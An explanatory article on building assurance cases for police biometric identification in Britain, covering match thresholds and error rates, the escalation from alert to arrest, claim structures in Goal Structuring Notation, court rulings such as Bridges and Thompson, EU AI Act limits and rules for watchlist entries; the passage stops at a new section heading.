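# Assurance cases for biometric identification: limits on scope, match thresholds, conditions for action and triggers for a pause

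## How a face match leads to action, and what an assurance case is

Biometrics is the measurement of bodily features, such as faces or fingerprints, to recognise people. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the system compares them with a single stored record. For example, a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's, and a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photo. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the system compares an unknown person, who need not claim an identity, with everyone on a list and reports anyone who looks similar enough. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, explains that police use face recognition for identification. Shops also use it this way to look out for people they have banned.

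Identification is harder to justify than verification because most of the people it searches have done nothing to prompt a search, and because it compares each face with many stored images, any of which might resemble it by chance.

In this invented example, a police van with a camera on its roof is parked in a shopping street, and some 20,000 people walk past in a day. The van's computer compares each face with a watchlist, the set of reference images of people the police want to find. The watchlist holds 18,000 images, and twenty of the people on it walk past that day. British police use vans of the same kind on the streets every week.

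### From two images to a score

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, lists in order the stages of computation between the camera and any police action. The camera takes pictures of people as they cross the zone of recognition, the space where focus and resolution are good enough. Software finds each face and converts its features into a template, a set of numbers. The police have already converted every watchlist image in the same way. The software then compares the template from the passer-by's picture (the probe image) with those from the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A higher score means a closer resemblance.

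The force sets a face-match threshold, and the system reports a match only when a score reaches it. In the invented van, the threshold is 55. That number means little outside the product it belongs to, because scales differ. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes police systems that score from 0 to 1 and use a threshold of 0.6. A score is also not a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that two pictures are 60% likely to show the same person. That likelihood depends partly on facts the software has no data on, such as whether anyone on the list is near the street.

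A higher threshold makes the system flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the people on the list. The police choose the threshold, and in doing so must take account of their duty to treat people equally.

Testers use two rates to describe the two kinds of error. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches of people on the list that return the right person. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system correctly flags nine, the TPIR is 90%. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches of people not on the list that still return a match. In live use, police call this the false alert rate. One false alert for every 1,000 such passers-by is an FPIR of 0.1%. Both examples follow the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which also describes how forces measure the TPIR. A missed person, unlike a false alert, produces nothing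 on screen for anyone to notice, so a force can put its own officers and staff on a special test list, send them through the crowd and count how many the system picks up.

The FPIR is easy to misread because it is a share of all the faces scanned. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, counted 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which only makes sense as a share of faces scanned. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was about one in 200.

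### Live, retrospective and operator-initiated search

Retrospective search is the most widespread of the three types that British police use. After a crime, an investigator gets an image from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, and a trained operator searches for similar faces among stored images. These are usually the custody photographs in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system returns a list of the most similar images. All forces in England and Wales use retrospective search, and POST counted 252,798 searches in 2024. A government factsheet, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), put the rate at over 25,000 a month by that December. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use only this type.

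Live search compares faces as people pass a camera, so it includes everyone who walks by. Police used it to scan 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and 13 of the 43 forces were using it by March 2026. That count is already out of date, because Cambridgeshire, which is not among the 13 forces named in the factsheet, scanned 56,000 faces in its first operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of live camera vans. The Metropolitan Police also piloted fixed cameras, which don't need a van, in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026.

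In an operator-initiated search, an officer is already dealing with someone who cannot or will not give a name. The officer photographs them with a phone app and searches the picture on the spot. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and the Metropolitan Police has been testing it. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, from the investigative unit of a civil liberties group, reported that Merseyside Police had the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area and that West Yorkshire expected to deploy it in 2026.

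Nobody outside the police forces has a complete running total of deployments, at least for live search. The minister Sarah Jones confirmed in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that forces have no duty to tell the Home Office when they deploy it. Parliament has passed no Act specifically about face recognition, so police rely on common law powers and general statutes on data protection, human rights and equality. In November 2026 the government promised such an Act and an independent oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

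### From watchlist to arrest

The escalation workflow is the series of steps by which a match leads to increasingly serious action against a person. For the van, it begins before leaving the station, with enrolment on the watchlist. An authorising officer, usually a superintendent or above, approves the deployment. The same officer should approve the criteria for the list, which have to fit a particular operation or policing objective, according to the College of Policing's *Watchlist*. Accurate software cannot correct an error in the list. If the list includes someone whose warrant a court has already cancelled, or the wrong photograph under the right name, the system may recognise the face correctly and still send officers after a person they have no reason to stop. Not everyone on the list is a suspect, since police also list missing and vulnerable people.

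Capture comes next. The authorising officer decides where and when the camera operates, which determines whose faces it captures. All 20,000 passers-by lose some privacy at this step even if nothing goes wrong, although the system should immediately delete the template of anyone who doesn't match a person on the list. Rain, glare or a downward glance can spoil an image, and the system may then miss someone on the list.

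The software makes the match, using a threshold that people chose. When a score reaches 55, the system issues an alert that shows officers the probe image and the watchlist image. At this point a false match has done the passer-by almost no harm, but a missed match may already have led to serious harm if the person who walked on was dangerous or was a missing child.

The next step is the operator's check, which the College of Policing calls adjudication. An engagement officer in the street, with the operator's help if needed, compares the two pictures and decides whether to go further. They are supposed to allow for the lighting, what the person was wearing or doing, and the system's known weaknesses. When they reject a wrong match, the passer-by will probably never hear of it, though the College's guidance lets the force keep the false alert for up to 31 days.

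If the engagement officer thinks the pictures show the same person, the approach begins, and from this point a mistaken match affects the person directly. A police officer stops them in public, perhaps in front of their family or employer, because they resemble someone else. The officer then checks their identity by asking questions, looking at documents or consulting police records, and an innocent person has to show that they are not the person they were matched to. This is harder for someone who carries no papers or speaks little English.

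The officer again decides whether to detain or arrest. The match does not supply the legal grounds. According to the factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*, the officer must form reasonable grounds for thinking that the person committed an offence, and must have a justification for the arrest. A person detained or arrested in error loses hours or days of liberty, and sometimes a job or a reputation. Many correct alerts do not lead to an arrest. The 2,067 true alerts in London in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests.

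The order of the steps depends on the type of search. In operator-initiated search, the officer approaches the person before running the search, so the officer can compare the result with the person in front of them. In retrospective search, an operator picks a likely image from the list and an investigator follows it up. The suspect may not know about the match until the police arrive at their door, and until then the police may have compared images only with other images. POST links this type of search to the wrongful arrest of a man in January 2026.

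Shops follow a shorter version of this process. Staff or a security company put a person on the list, the alert goes to a guard or a manager, and the last step is usually a request to leave. A misidentified shopper loses access to an ordinary place without anyone having to meet the legal test for an arrest. The government plans a separate code for businesses. At borders, when a passport gate fails to recognise the passport's rightful holder, they have to see an officer and lose some time. Live search at ports, which the Home Office's immigration enforcement command is due to expand, is closer to police use and can end in detention.

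Fingerprint, iris and voice systems also use a template, a score, a threshold and a human decision. Most public evidence on how those decisions go in practice is about face recognition.

### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, such as test results and logs; and the argument that connects them. For the van, one claim might be that officers reject most false matches before they approach anyone. The evidence might be a trial in which testers inserted false matches among the real alerts. The argument would have to include reasons to expect officers to behave the same way on a busy Saturday as they did in a trial they knew about. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and engineers often draw the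 whole structure as a diagram.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the top claim in every such case should be that the system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Some risk will therefore remain, and somebody has to say how much is acceptable. The framework was written for the US Department of Defense. A police version has to count unjustified interference with people's rights among the risks, and that can happen even when the equipment works exactly as its makers intended.

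The part of the claim about outcomes is easy to neglect. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. The Croydon pilot scanned almost as many people, also with one false alert by the Metropolitan Police's account, and the Home Office credits it with 173 arrests. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the Croydon error count. Even if that count is right, the two deployments had the same number of errors but very different results, and an assurance case that covered only errors would not show the difference.

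A checklist records that someone has done certain things. The factsheet of December 2025 gave this kind of assurance about retrospective search by stating that police had reissued their training and guidance to remind users that a match is only one piece of intelligence. Eleven months later, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know this, and that some had not made enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. A checklist would have correctly recorded that the guidance was issued, but only evidence about what investigators do could have shown that some of them did not treat matches as intelligence. Kapusta and colleagues add that separate teams with separate checklists miss faults that span their areas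 of responsibility. Their example is a safety board that approves a robot's mechanics without realising that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

Impact assessments come closer to an assurance case. The College of Policing guidance asks forces for separate assessments of the impact on data protection, equality and the community. Each sets out who a deployment might harm and what the force will do about it, so it is a good source of claims to test. But an assessment can name the officer's check as a safeguard without showing that the check works. An assurance case that did this would be missing a central step in its argument.

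A vendor's accuracy figure is usually evidence about the match alone, with little bearing on who is on the watchlist or what officers do with an alert. The College tells forces to test vendors' claims for their own use, and independent results need the same care. The National Physical Laboratory, a British testing institute, examined the live algorithm that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use. At their settings it found an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not, with a list of 10,000 images. The invented van's list has 18,000 images. A longer list gives each passer-by more people to be mistaken for, so even if the van ran the same software, its case could not copy the laboratory's figure.

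## Writing the main claims and dividing them into parts that can be checked

If the assurance case for the van opened with the claim that "the system is accurate and fair", almost any evidence would seem to support it, including a figure from a laboratory test with a shorter watchlist. A useful top claim is one that poor results from a day's use on the street could prove false.

### Making the top claim specific enough to fail

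"Accurate" can refer to several measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, a Cambridge study of police face recognition, gives the example of a system that scans 10,000 people and reports ten matches, seven of them wrong. Its false positive rate is 0.07%, but only 30% of its matches are right, so a police force could call it accurate and a critic could call it inaccurate. "Fair" is even less precise. It might mean that errors are equally common in every ethnic group, that police don't use the system mainly in poorer areas, or that someone they stop by mistake can get an apology.

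Statements of purpose can be just as vague. The Metropolitan Police web page on face recognition lists preventing and detecting crime, finding wanted criminals, safeguarding vulnerable people and protecting people from harm. That is reasonable for a public introduction, but no result from a shopping street could show that a face recognition van had failed to protect people from harm.

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, asks for claims to be written as propositions, with a defined scope, criteria for acceptable performance and the limits within which the case is valid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, ties every claim to one system configuration, task, environment, body of evidence and "authority structure", meaning who is allowed to do what. It is easy to leave the authority structure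 out of a case for face recognition, but it matters because the same software at the same threshold can lead to a discreet second check in one police force and an arrest in another.

For the van, then, the top claim has to name the software version and its settings, the place and times, the purpose, the actions that officers may take, the people affected and the limits on error. In full, it might read:

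> On ten authorised Saturdays, between 10am and 6pm, a police van in the High Street will use version 4.2 of its matching software, at a threshold of 55, to look for people on a watchlist of 18,000 images. Everyone on the watchlist is wanted by a court, suspected of an offence on a published list of serious offences, or missing and at risk of harm. Searching for them among the faces of the 20,000 people who walk past each day is lawful, necessary, proportionate and not discriminatory. The system will correctly flag at least 80% of the people on the watchlist who walk past. Over the ten days it will produce no more than 20 false alerts, and officers will approach no more than five people because of them. Officers may question a person after an alert, but they will not arrest anyone because of a match alone.

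The van and the limits are invented, and in a real case the authorising officer would have to defend the limits. They imply that the van correctly flags at least 16 of the 20 listed people who pass on a typical day, and wrongly flags about one in 10,000 of everyone else. A 21st false alert would make the claim false. The claim would not cover the van after a software update or on an eleventh Saturday, so the force would need to revise the case before continuing.

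### Drawing the argument

The top claim above is too long to put in a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lists "the essay in the box" among the common errors in drawing these arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, avoids this by using different shapes for different parts of an argument. A claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle. A strategy, in a parallelogram, explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one. A solution, in a circle, points to an item of evidence. Context boxes hold definitions and limits, so the software version, the dates and the list of offences can go there to keep the goal short. Two further shapes hold assumptions, which the author states without support, and justifications, which explain why the author chose an approach.

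Arrows with solid heads connect a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context. Here is one small part of the van's case in plain text, with the support running downwards:

```
GOAL         Officers reject at least three in four false
  |          matches before they approach anyone.
  |
  |-- CONTEXT      A false match is an alert for someone
  |                who is not the listed person.
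  |
  |-- ASSUMPTION   Officers check as carefully in the
  |                street as they did in the trial.
  |
STRATEGY     Argue from a trial in which the testers
  |          knew the right answers.
  |
GOAL         In the trial, officers rejected 46 of the
  |          50 false matches that testers inserted.
  |
SOLUTION     Trial log and the testers' answer sheet.
```

An auditor can easily check the lower goal against the log, but not the assumption. Someone who saw only the figure of 46 out of 50 could miss the assumption, whereas the diagram shows it next to the claim that depends on it.

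Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation for the same material. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad et al., 2024) lists it with GSN and structured prose as alternative formats. The two goals above become claims, the strategy becomes the argument, and the solution becomes evidence. CAE has no separate shapes for context and assumptions, so authors have to write them into the claims and arguments or add them as notes. But it encourages authors to write out the reasoning between evidence and claim, whereas GSN allows them to leave the strategy out. Adelard, which makes software for drawing such cases, accepts this omission where the step is straightforward, but it seldom is in a police case.

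GSN also forbids circular support. A force could not argue that alerts are reliable because trained officers act on them and then defend acting on them because they are reliable. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. The SCSC standard points out that following the notation does not make a claim true. A neat diagram can set out a bad argument, and weaknesses of that kind are left to the review of the finished case.

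### Five subclaims for the van

The top claim combines matters that different people control and that need different kinds of evidence. Four subclaims follow the escalation workflow from the watchlist to the arrest, and a fifth covers what happens as conditions change.

| Part | Subclaim in full | What an auditor could inspect | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The law allows this use. Everyone on the watchlist meets the approved criteria on the day, and police have no less intrusive way of finding them that would work as well. The benefit justifies the intrusion on everyone who passes. The van searches only in the High Street at the authorised times. | Legal advice; the signed authorisation and proportionality assessment; a random sample of list entries, checked against current court and police records; a record of the other methods considered | The authorising officer |
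| Threshold | At a threshold of 55, with this list and in this street, the system correctly flags at least 80% of the listed people who pass and produces no more than 20 false alerts in ten days. False alerts do not fall disproportionately on any group. | Independent tests of the same version, threshold and list size, with results by group; results for staff whom the force sent past the camera; the alert log | The force's technical lead |
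| Action gates | Officers approach, detain or arrest a person only after they have met and logged the conditions for that step. They never arrest on a match alone. | Time-stamped logs, compared with body-worn video; the grounds for arrest in custody records | The officer in command on the day |
| Override | Officers reject at least three in four false matches before they approach anyone. Any officer can end an encounter that began with a wrong match without asking a supervisor. | The trial with inserted false matches; the log of rejected alerts; interviews with junior officers | The head of the unit that trains and staffs the van |
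| Monitoring and pausing | By the end of each day the force checks for changes that could undermine the other four subclaims. If a pause trigger occurs, the van stops searching until a review is complete. | The dated list of triggers; daily monitoring records; records of an earlier pause or a rehearsal | A senior officer outside the operation who has the power to stop it |

The numbers in the separate parts have to be consistent with one another. If the system produces 20 false alerts and officers reject 15 of them, they approach five people by mistake, which is the limit in the top claim. If it produced 40 and officers rejected the same share, they would approach ten, and the top claim would be false even though the override subclaim was still true.

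The parts can also affect one another. A lower threshold produces more alerts, and officers who face twice as many may look at each one for half as long. This could weaken the override subclaim even though nobody has changed the training. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the same problem in robots, where components that pass their own tests can fail as a system because their assumptions do not match. This is a reason to give the top claim an owner too, most naturally a chief officer, who checks that a change in one part doesn't undermine another.

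Police forces have had trouble naming owners for subclaims. *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, published by Local Government Lawyer, reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, made 107 recommendations after auditing five forces. The headline gives the regulator's central message. When a subclaim has no owner, each department tends to expect another to look after it.

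The vendor is not in the table's last column. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the report of a German research project, distinguishes a manufacturer's top claim, which concerns the intended use of its product, from an operator's, which concerns the actual use. For the van, this means the vendor can own a claim about how version 4.2 performs with clear, well-lit images, but the force has to own the claim that images from the High Street are clear and well lit enough for that result to apply. If the vendor has written an assurance case, the force can attach it as support for the threshold subclaim, but then has to check each of the vendor's assumptions in the street.

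The last subclaim is the hardest to support in advance. A written promise to pause is weaker evidence than a record of a real pause, because the pressure to continue comes later, when the van is booked and the officers are on shift. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police stopped its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Somebody in that force therefore had both the information and the authority to stop. An auditor would still want to know how long deployments continued after the first signs of trouble.

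### Safety claims and rights claims

The van's top claim combines a safety claim, that harm is rare enough, with a rights claim, that an interference with people's rights is justified. The limit of five mistaken approaches is part of the safety claim, and the sentence about lawful, necessary and proportionate searches is the rights claim. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must pursue a legitimate aim, have a sufficiently clear basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. A separate article forbids discrimination.

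Shaun Thompson's case shows how much safety claims and rights claims can differ. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's live system matched Thompson, a community worker in London, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. Under a safety claim, this is one false alert and one mistaken approach, and the claim could easily still hold. A rights claim raises other questions, such as what grounds the officers had for the threat and whether they needed his fingerprints to clear up the mistake. The answers don't depend on how many other scans in London were uneventful.

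A safety claim is also mostly about mistakes. On a typical day, 19,980 people who are not on the list walk past. If the system correctly ignores all of them, there is nothing more to record about them under the safety claim, but the rights claim still covers them.

Each element of a rights claim needs separate evidence, and it is easy to read too much into a court ruling. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two High Court judges dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. They held that the policy was clear enough, and limited officers' discretion enough, to be "in accordance with the law". The claimants had not challenged the policy's proportionality or brought a claim under the public sector equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that the court did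 not consider whether using the technology was necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate.

The judgment therefore gives good support for one element of the rights claim in a force's assurance case, provided that the force's own policy is as specific as London's. It gives no support for necessity. For proportionality, it shows which evidence is relevant, because the judges gave weight to the assessment that the London policy requires before every deployment. An auditor can ask for these assessments and check whether the person writing one ever refused or changed a deployment because of it.

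Engineers first wrote assurance cases about physical safety, but the method can also support claims about rights. *Fair by design* (2024) extends it to ethical properties such as fairness and presents the case as a way for affected people to examine a developer's claims. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, build ethics cases from the requirements of a system's users. Users' requirements would be a poor starting point for the van, because its users are police officers. Passers-by have the most at stake and never chose to use it, so somebody has to ask them what they would find unacceptable.

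### Whether such a system should have an assurance case at all

Some critics think a police force is already making a mistake by writing a case like this one. Privacy International (2026), a charity that campaigns against surveillance, told the Home Office that live face recognition in public places "can never meet the requirements of proportionality" and that police should stop using it immediately. It starts from the rule that an interference with rights must be the least restrictive way of achieving a legitimate aim. Live search takes biometric data from everyone in a public place, usually without consent, to find a few people. Those who know about it may avoid protests or certain company. These objections would apply equally to a system that made no errors, so evidence of low error rates does not answer them.

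The charity also argues from results. The Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests in 2024–25 came from 3,147,436 scanned faces, about one arrest for every 3,270 faces, and many were for lower-level offences such as theft. A force could answer this by restricting its list to serious offences, or by showing that it had tried and failed to find the same people by other means. The numbers also carry less legal weight than they seem to. In 2020 the Court of Appeal, ruling on live trials in South Wales, held that an impact of very little weight does not become weightier simply because other people were affected too. It said the proportionality assessment is "not a mathematical one; it is an exercise which calls for judgement", as quoted in Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020). By the same reasoning, a force should not offer a low false alert rate as proof that its use is proportionate.

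The charity would prohibit police from using face recognition for live search, for operator-initiated search, or to identify protesters, journalists' sources or people near polling stations. It would allow retrospective search with a judge's prior approval, for purposes such as finding trafficking victims or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes. It also wants police to publish how many searches they run, how many produce leads and how many misidentify someone, which is much of what an auditor would need for an assurance case. It therefore objects to assuring some uses but not others, and the use in the van's top claim is one it objects to.

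A partial reply is to make legality and necessity separate claims that must hold before anybody discusses an error budget. In GSN, a goal depends on all its supporting goals together, so a strong result under one cannot make up for a failure under another. If the law does not allow the van's use, or if officers could find the same people by knocking on their doors, the scope subclaim is false and the case fails, however good the software is. The authorising officer should therefore settle legality and necessity before the technical lead starts comparing thresholds, since a force that has already paid for tests and booked the van will find it harder to conclude that it didn't need one.

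This answers the complaint that an assurance case trades rights against error rates, at least for legality and necessity. Proportionality cannot be fully judged before deployment, because whether the benefit justifies the intrusion depends partly on how many people the van finds and how many innocent people officers stop. Discrimination depends partly on who those innocent people are. The authorising officer therefore has to make a provisional judgement on both and review it when the results are in, and those numbers then affect a decision about rights.

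The objection most clearly remains when it is categorical. If scanning everyone in a street is always disproportionate, the scope subclaim is false for every van, whatever the logs or trials show. The police and the charity could agree on every fact about the High Street and still disagree about this. An assurance case can record the disagreement, but a force's own authorising officer is badly placed to settle it. Courts and Parliament should do that, and the Home Office has so far chosen new safeguards and a watchdog rather than a ban.

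An assurance case for one van on ten Saturdays also leaves out the combined effect of many vans. Each deployment might be defensible, but together they could leave people with few places to walk unrecognised, and no single authorising officer is responsible for justifying that combined effect.

A completed case may also make a doubtful use look respectable. Radiya-Dixit designed an audit for outsiders to apply to police face recognition. All three deployments she examined failed its minimum standards, and she warned that even a good result "does not green-light the technology's adoption". A police assurance case needs the same warning on its first page, because the force that writes it usually wants to use the technology.

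## Setting limits on who is searched for, where and when

The scope subclaim for the van is that everyone on the watchlist meets the approved criteria, and that the cameras search only in the High Street at the authorised times. An auditor can check this only if the criteria are specific enough for two people with the same records to agree on whether a name, camera position or use of the footage is allowed. English courts now require some of this precision, but a good assurance case needs to be more precise than the courts require.

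### Why open discretion fails in law

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over two live facial recognition deployments at which he said the cameras had captured him. One was in a shopping street in December 2017. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police used three watchlists there. The first held one suspect in a serious crime, the second 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The force's lists could also include people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

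Bridges lost in the lower court and won on appeal. In the later London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarise the appeal court's two concerns as the "who question" and the "where question". The force's policy covered suspects, people with warrants against them and vulnerable people, all of which were objective categories. But it also allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which the court found too uncertain and subjective. None of the force's documents contained criteria for where the cameras could go. The force's use of facial recognition was therefore not "in accordance with the law". Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, notes that the force had also failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment and to comply with its equality duty.

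Open-ended discretion fails in law for much the same reason that a vague claim fails in an assurance case. If a force may list anyone it wants intelligence about, no entry can break the rule. The courts accept that police need some discretion, even broad discretion, as long as a rule, rather than the officer's own wishes, sets its limits.

*Bridges* set a fairly low minimum for these limits. Mr Bridges's lawyers had argued that watchlists should hold only serious criminals at large, and that police should need a reasonable suspicion that the people they sought would be at the location. Neither court thought the law required this. But the Court of Appeal regarded the automatic and almost instant deletion of unmatched faces as "crucial", and indicated that a force's policy should require it.

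### How much detail was enough in London

The case that Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo brought against the Metropolitan Police tested a much more detailed policy. Police stopped Thompson after he was matched to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm, so officers were questioning the alleged victim because they thought he might be the suspect. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match but let Thompson go only after checking police records about his brother and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, saw the stop. She told the court that she had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because police would be using the cameras there.

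The force later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and in September 2024 it replaced the policy that applied when officers stopped him. The hearing on 27 and 28 January 2026 was only about the new policy, which permits live search in a hotspot for crime or missing people, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a listed person is likely to be. To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each one by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days with crimes. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area.

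The claimants argued that this still let police choose almost any busy place in London. They objected that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot, and that the watchlist need not be connected to the place, so a person who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened, urged the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than the courts had in 2020.

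On 21 April 2026 the judges rejected all these arguments. They held that the rules on purpose, people and place work together, and that a proportionality assessment is also compulsory. They took "operational experience" to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied to the top-quarter test, rather than an officer's hunch. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), quiet areas can qualify as hotspots and many busy ones do not. Starkey (2026) reported that evening in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

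The ruling on the link between people and place matters most for an assurance case. Suspects in the hotspot's main types of crime have such a link, but the force accepted that suspects in other serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and certain supervised offenders need not have one. The judges reasoned that if a list could be used to find some people, adding others did not increase the intrusion on passers-by. That is doubtful for safety, because a longer list raises the risk of a false match. The judges also said they were not deciding whether such lists were effective policing, which the van's authorising officer does have to decide.

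### Stricter limits in new law

The British government's plans of 4 November 2026 would go further than *Bridges*. A new law would require police use of the technology to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office says means using it only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. This resembles the condition that the courts had thought unnecessary, but "could be present" is a weak test, because any of the 18,000 people on the van's watchlist could be in the High Street on a Saturday. The wording will be useful only if the final law or code also requires officers to record why they expect someone to be there.

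A new independent regulator would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies. It would advise on standards and check compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek an injunction against a force. The government would write a statutory code for police in consultation with the regulator, and a separate code for private users such as shops. The government also promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. These were still proposals in November, so anyone writing an assurance case now has to rely on existing law and the force's own policy.

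The European Union has already gone much further with its AI Act of 2024, which does not bind British police at home. Article 5 bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
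- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious offences, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it in advance. In an urgent case, police may start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. The missing people and some of the suspects the van searches for might qualify, but a force would struggle to describe 18,000 people as specifically targeted.

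Article 26(10) covers searches after the event. Police need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search stored images for a particular suspect or convicted person. They may not run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception would often cover an investigator who searches for an unknown face from a shop's CCTV.

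Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 26(10) is one of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date for this kind of system to 2 December 2027.

### Deciding who may be on the list

For the van, each watchlist entry needs a code that gives the ground for including the person, and every ground needs a record that somebody can look up. The van's top claim allows only three grounds:

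| Code | Ground | Record to check on the morning | When the entry must end |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | A court wants the person | The court's current record | The court cancels the warrant, or police carry it out |
| S | Police suspect the person of an offence on the published list | The crime report, with the investigator's reasons | Police find the person, or the investigator no longer suspects them |
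| M | The person is missing and at risk of harm | The missing-person report and risk assessment | Someone confirms that the person is safe |

Each entry also needs an expiry date, because the person who compiles the list may never hear about events that should end it. The van's rule could be that the software drops an entry after 28 days unless the investigator renews it. The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, both build each list within 24 hours of a deployment. That is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons for each entry are still current. If a police database still shows a warrant that the court cancelled in March, a list built from it this morning will contain the same mistake.

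The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) has a good rule for people on bail or under court orders. The force lists them only if they live or offend in the local police division and an alert would be useful, either because being at the station would breach a condition or because the condition allows officers to check on them without further suspicion. By contrast, the Metropolitan Police's list of possible hotspot offences includes theft, drugs, fraud, property damage and immigration offences, so it excludes rather little.

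The source of the image needs its own rule. The railway force normally uses only custody photographs, usually the most recent. In exceptional cases, a senior commander can approve a CCTV image to prevent serious harm, after a written assessment of whether the picture is good enough and why other methods would not work. Police could apply the same rule to the van when searching for suspects and people wanted by a court, and allow a family photograph for a missing person. If they have no permitted image, they should not use one from social media or a driving licence merely because they can get it.

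Police may hold a custody photograph that they should no longer have. In 2012 the High Court ruled in *R (RMC) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* that the force's policy of keeping photographs of people who were never convicted was unlawful. A government review in 2017 gave such people a way to apply for deletion, but this does little to help those who don't know that police still have their picture. Each entry should therefore show when police took the photograph and how that case ended. A person cleared years ago may still be a proper suspect, but somebody needs to confirm that the force may keep and use the old image.

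Image quality affects both kinds of error. British Transport Police ask for a picture like a passport photograph, with the full face, a neutral expression, even lighting and a plain background. According to the force's policy, poorer images can make the software perform worse and may increase false matches. The policy gives 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes as the typical requirement for live camera systems. That range is too wide to be a rule, so the van's technical lead should set one minimum for the software in use and log every watchlist image that fails it.

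Children and victims need extra safeguards. The London policy allows police to list a victim of serious crime only when specific intelligence suggests that the person is likely to be there, and only if this is necessary for an investigation or the victim's safety. For the van, a named inspector should approve every entry for someone under 18 and confirm that the photograph is recent, since children's faces change quickly. Code M should appear on the alert, so that officers know they are approaching someone who may need help. A teenager or an abused partner may have fled from whoever reported them missing, so officers should not assume that they want that person to find them.

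### Limiting what the cameras and the data can do

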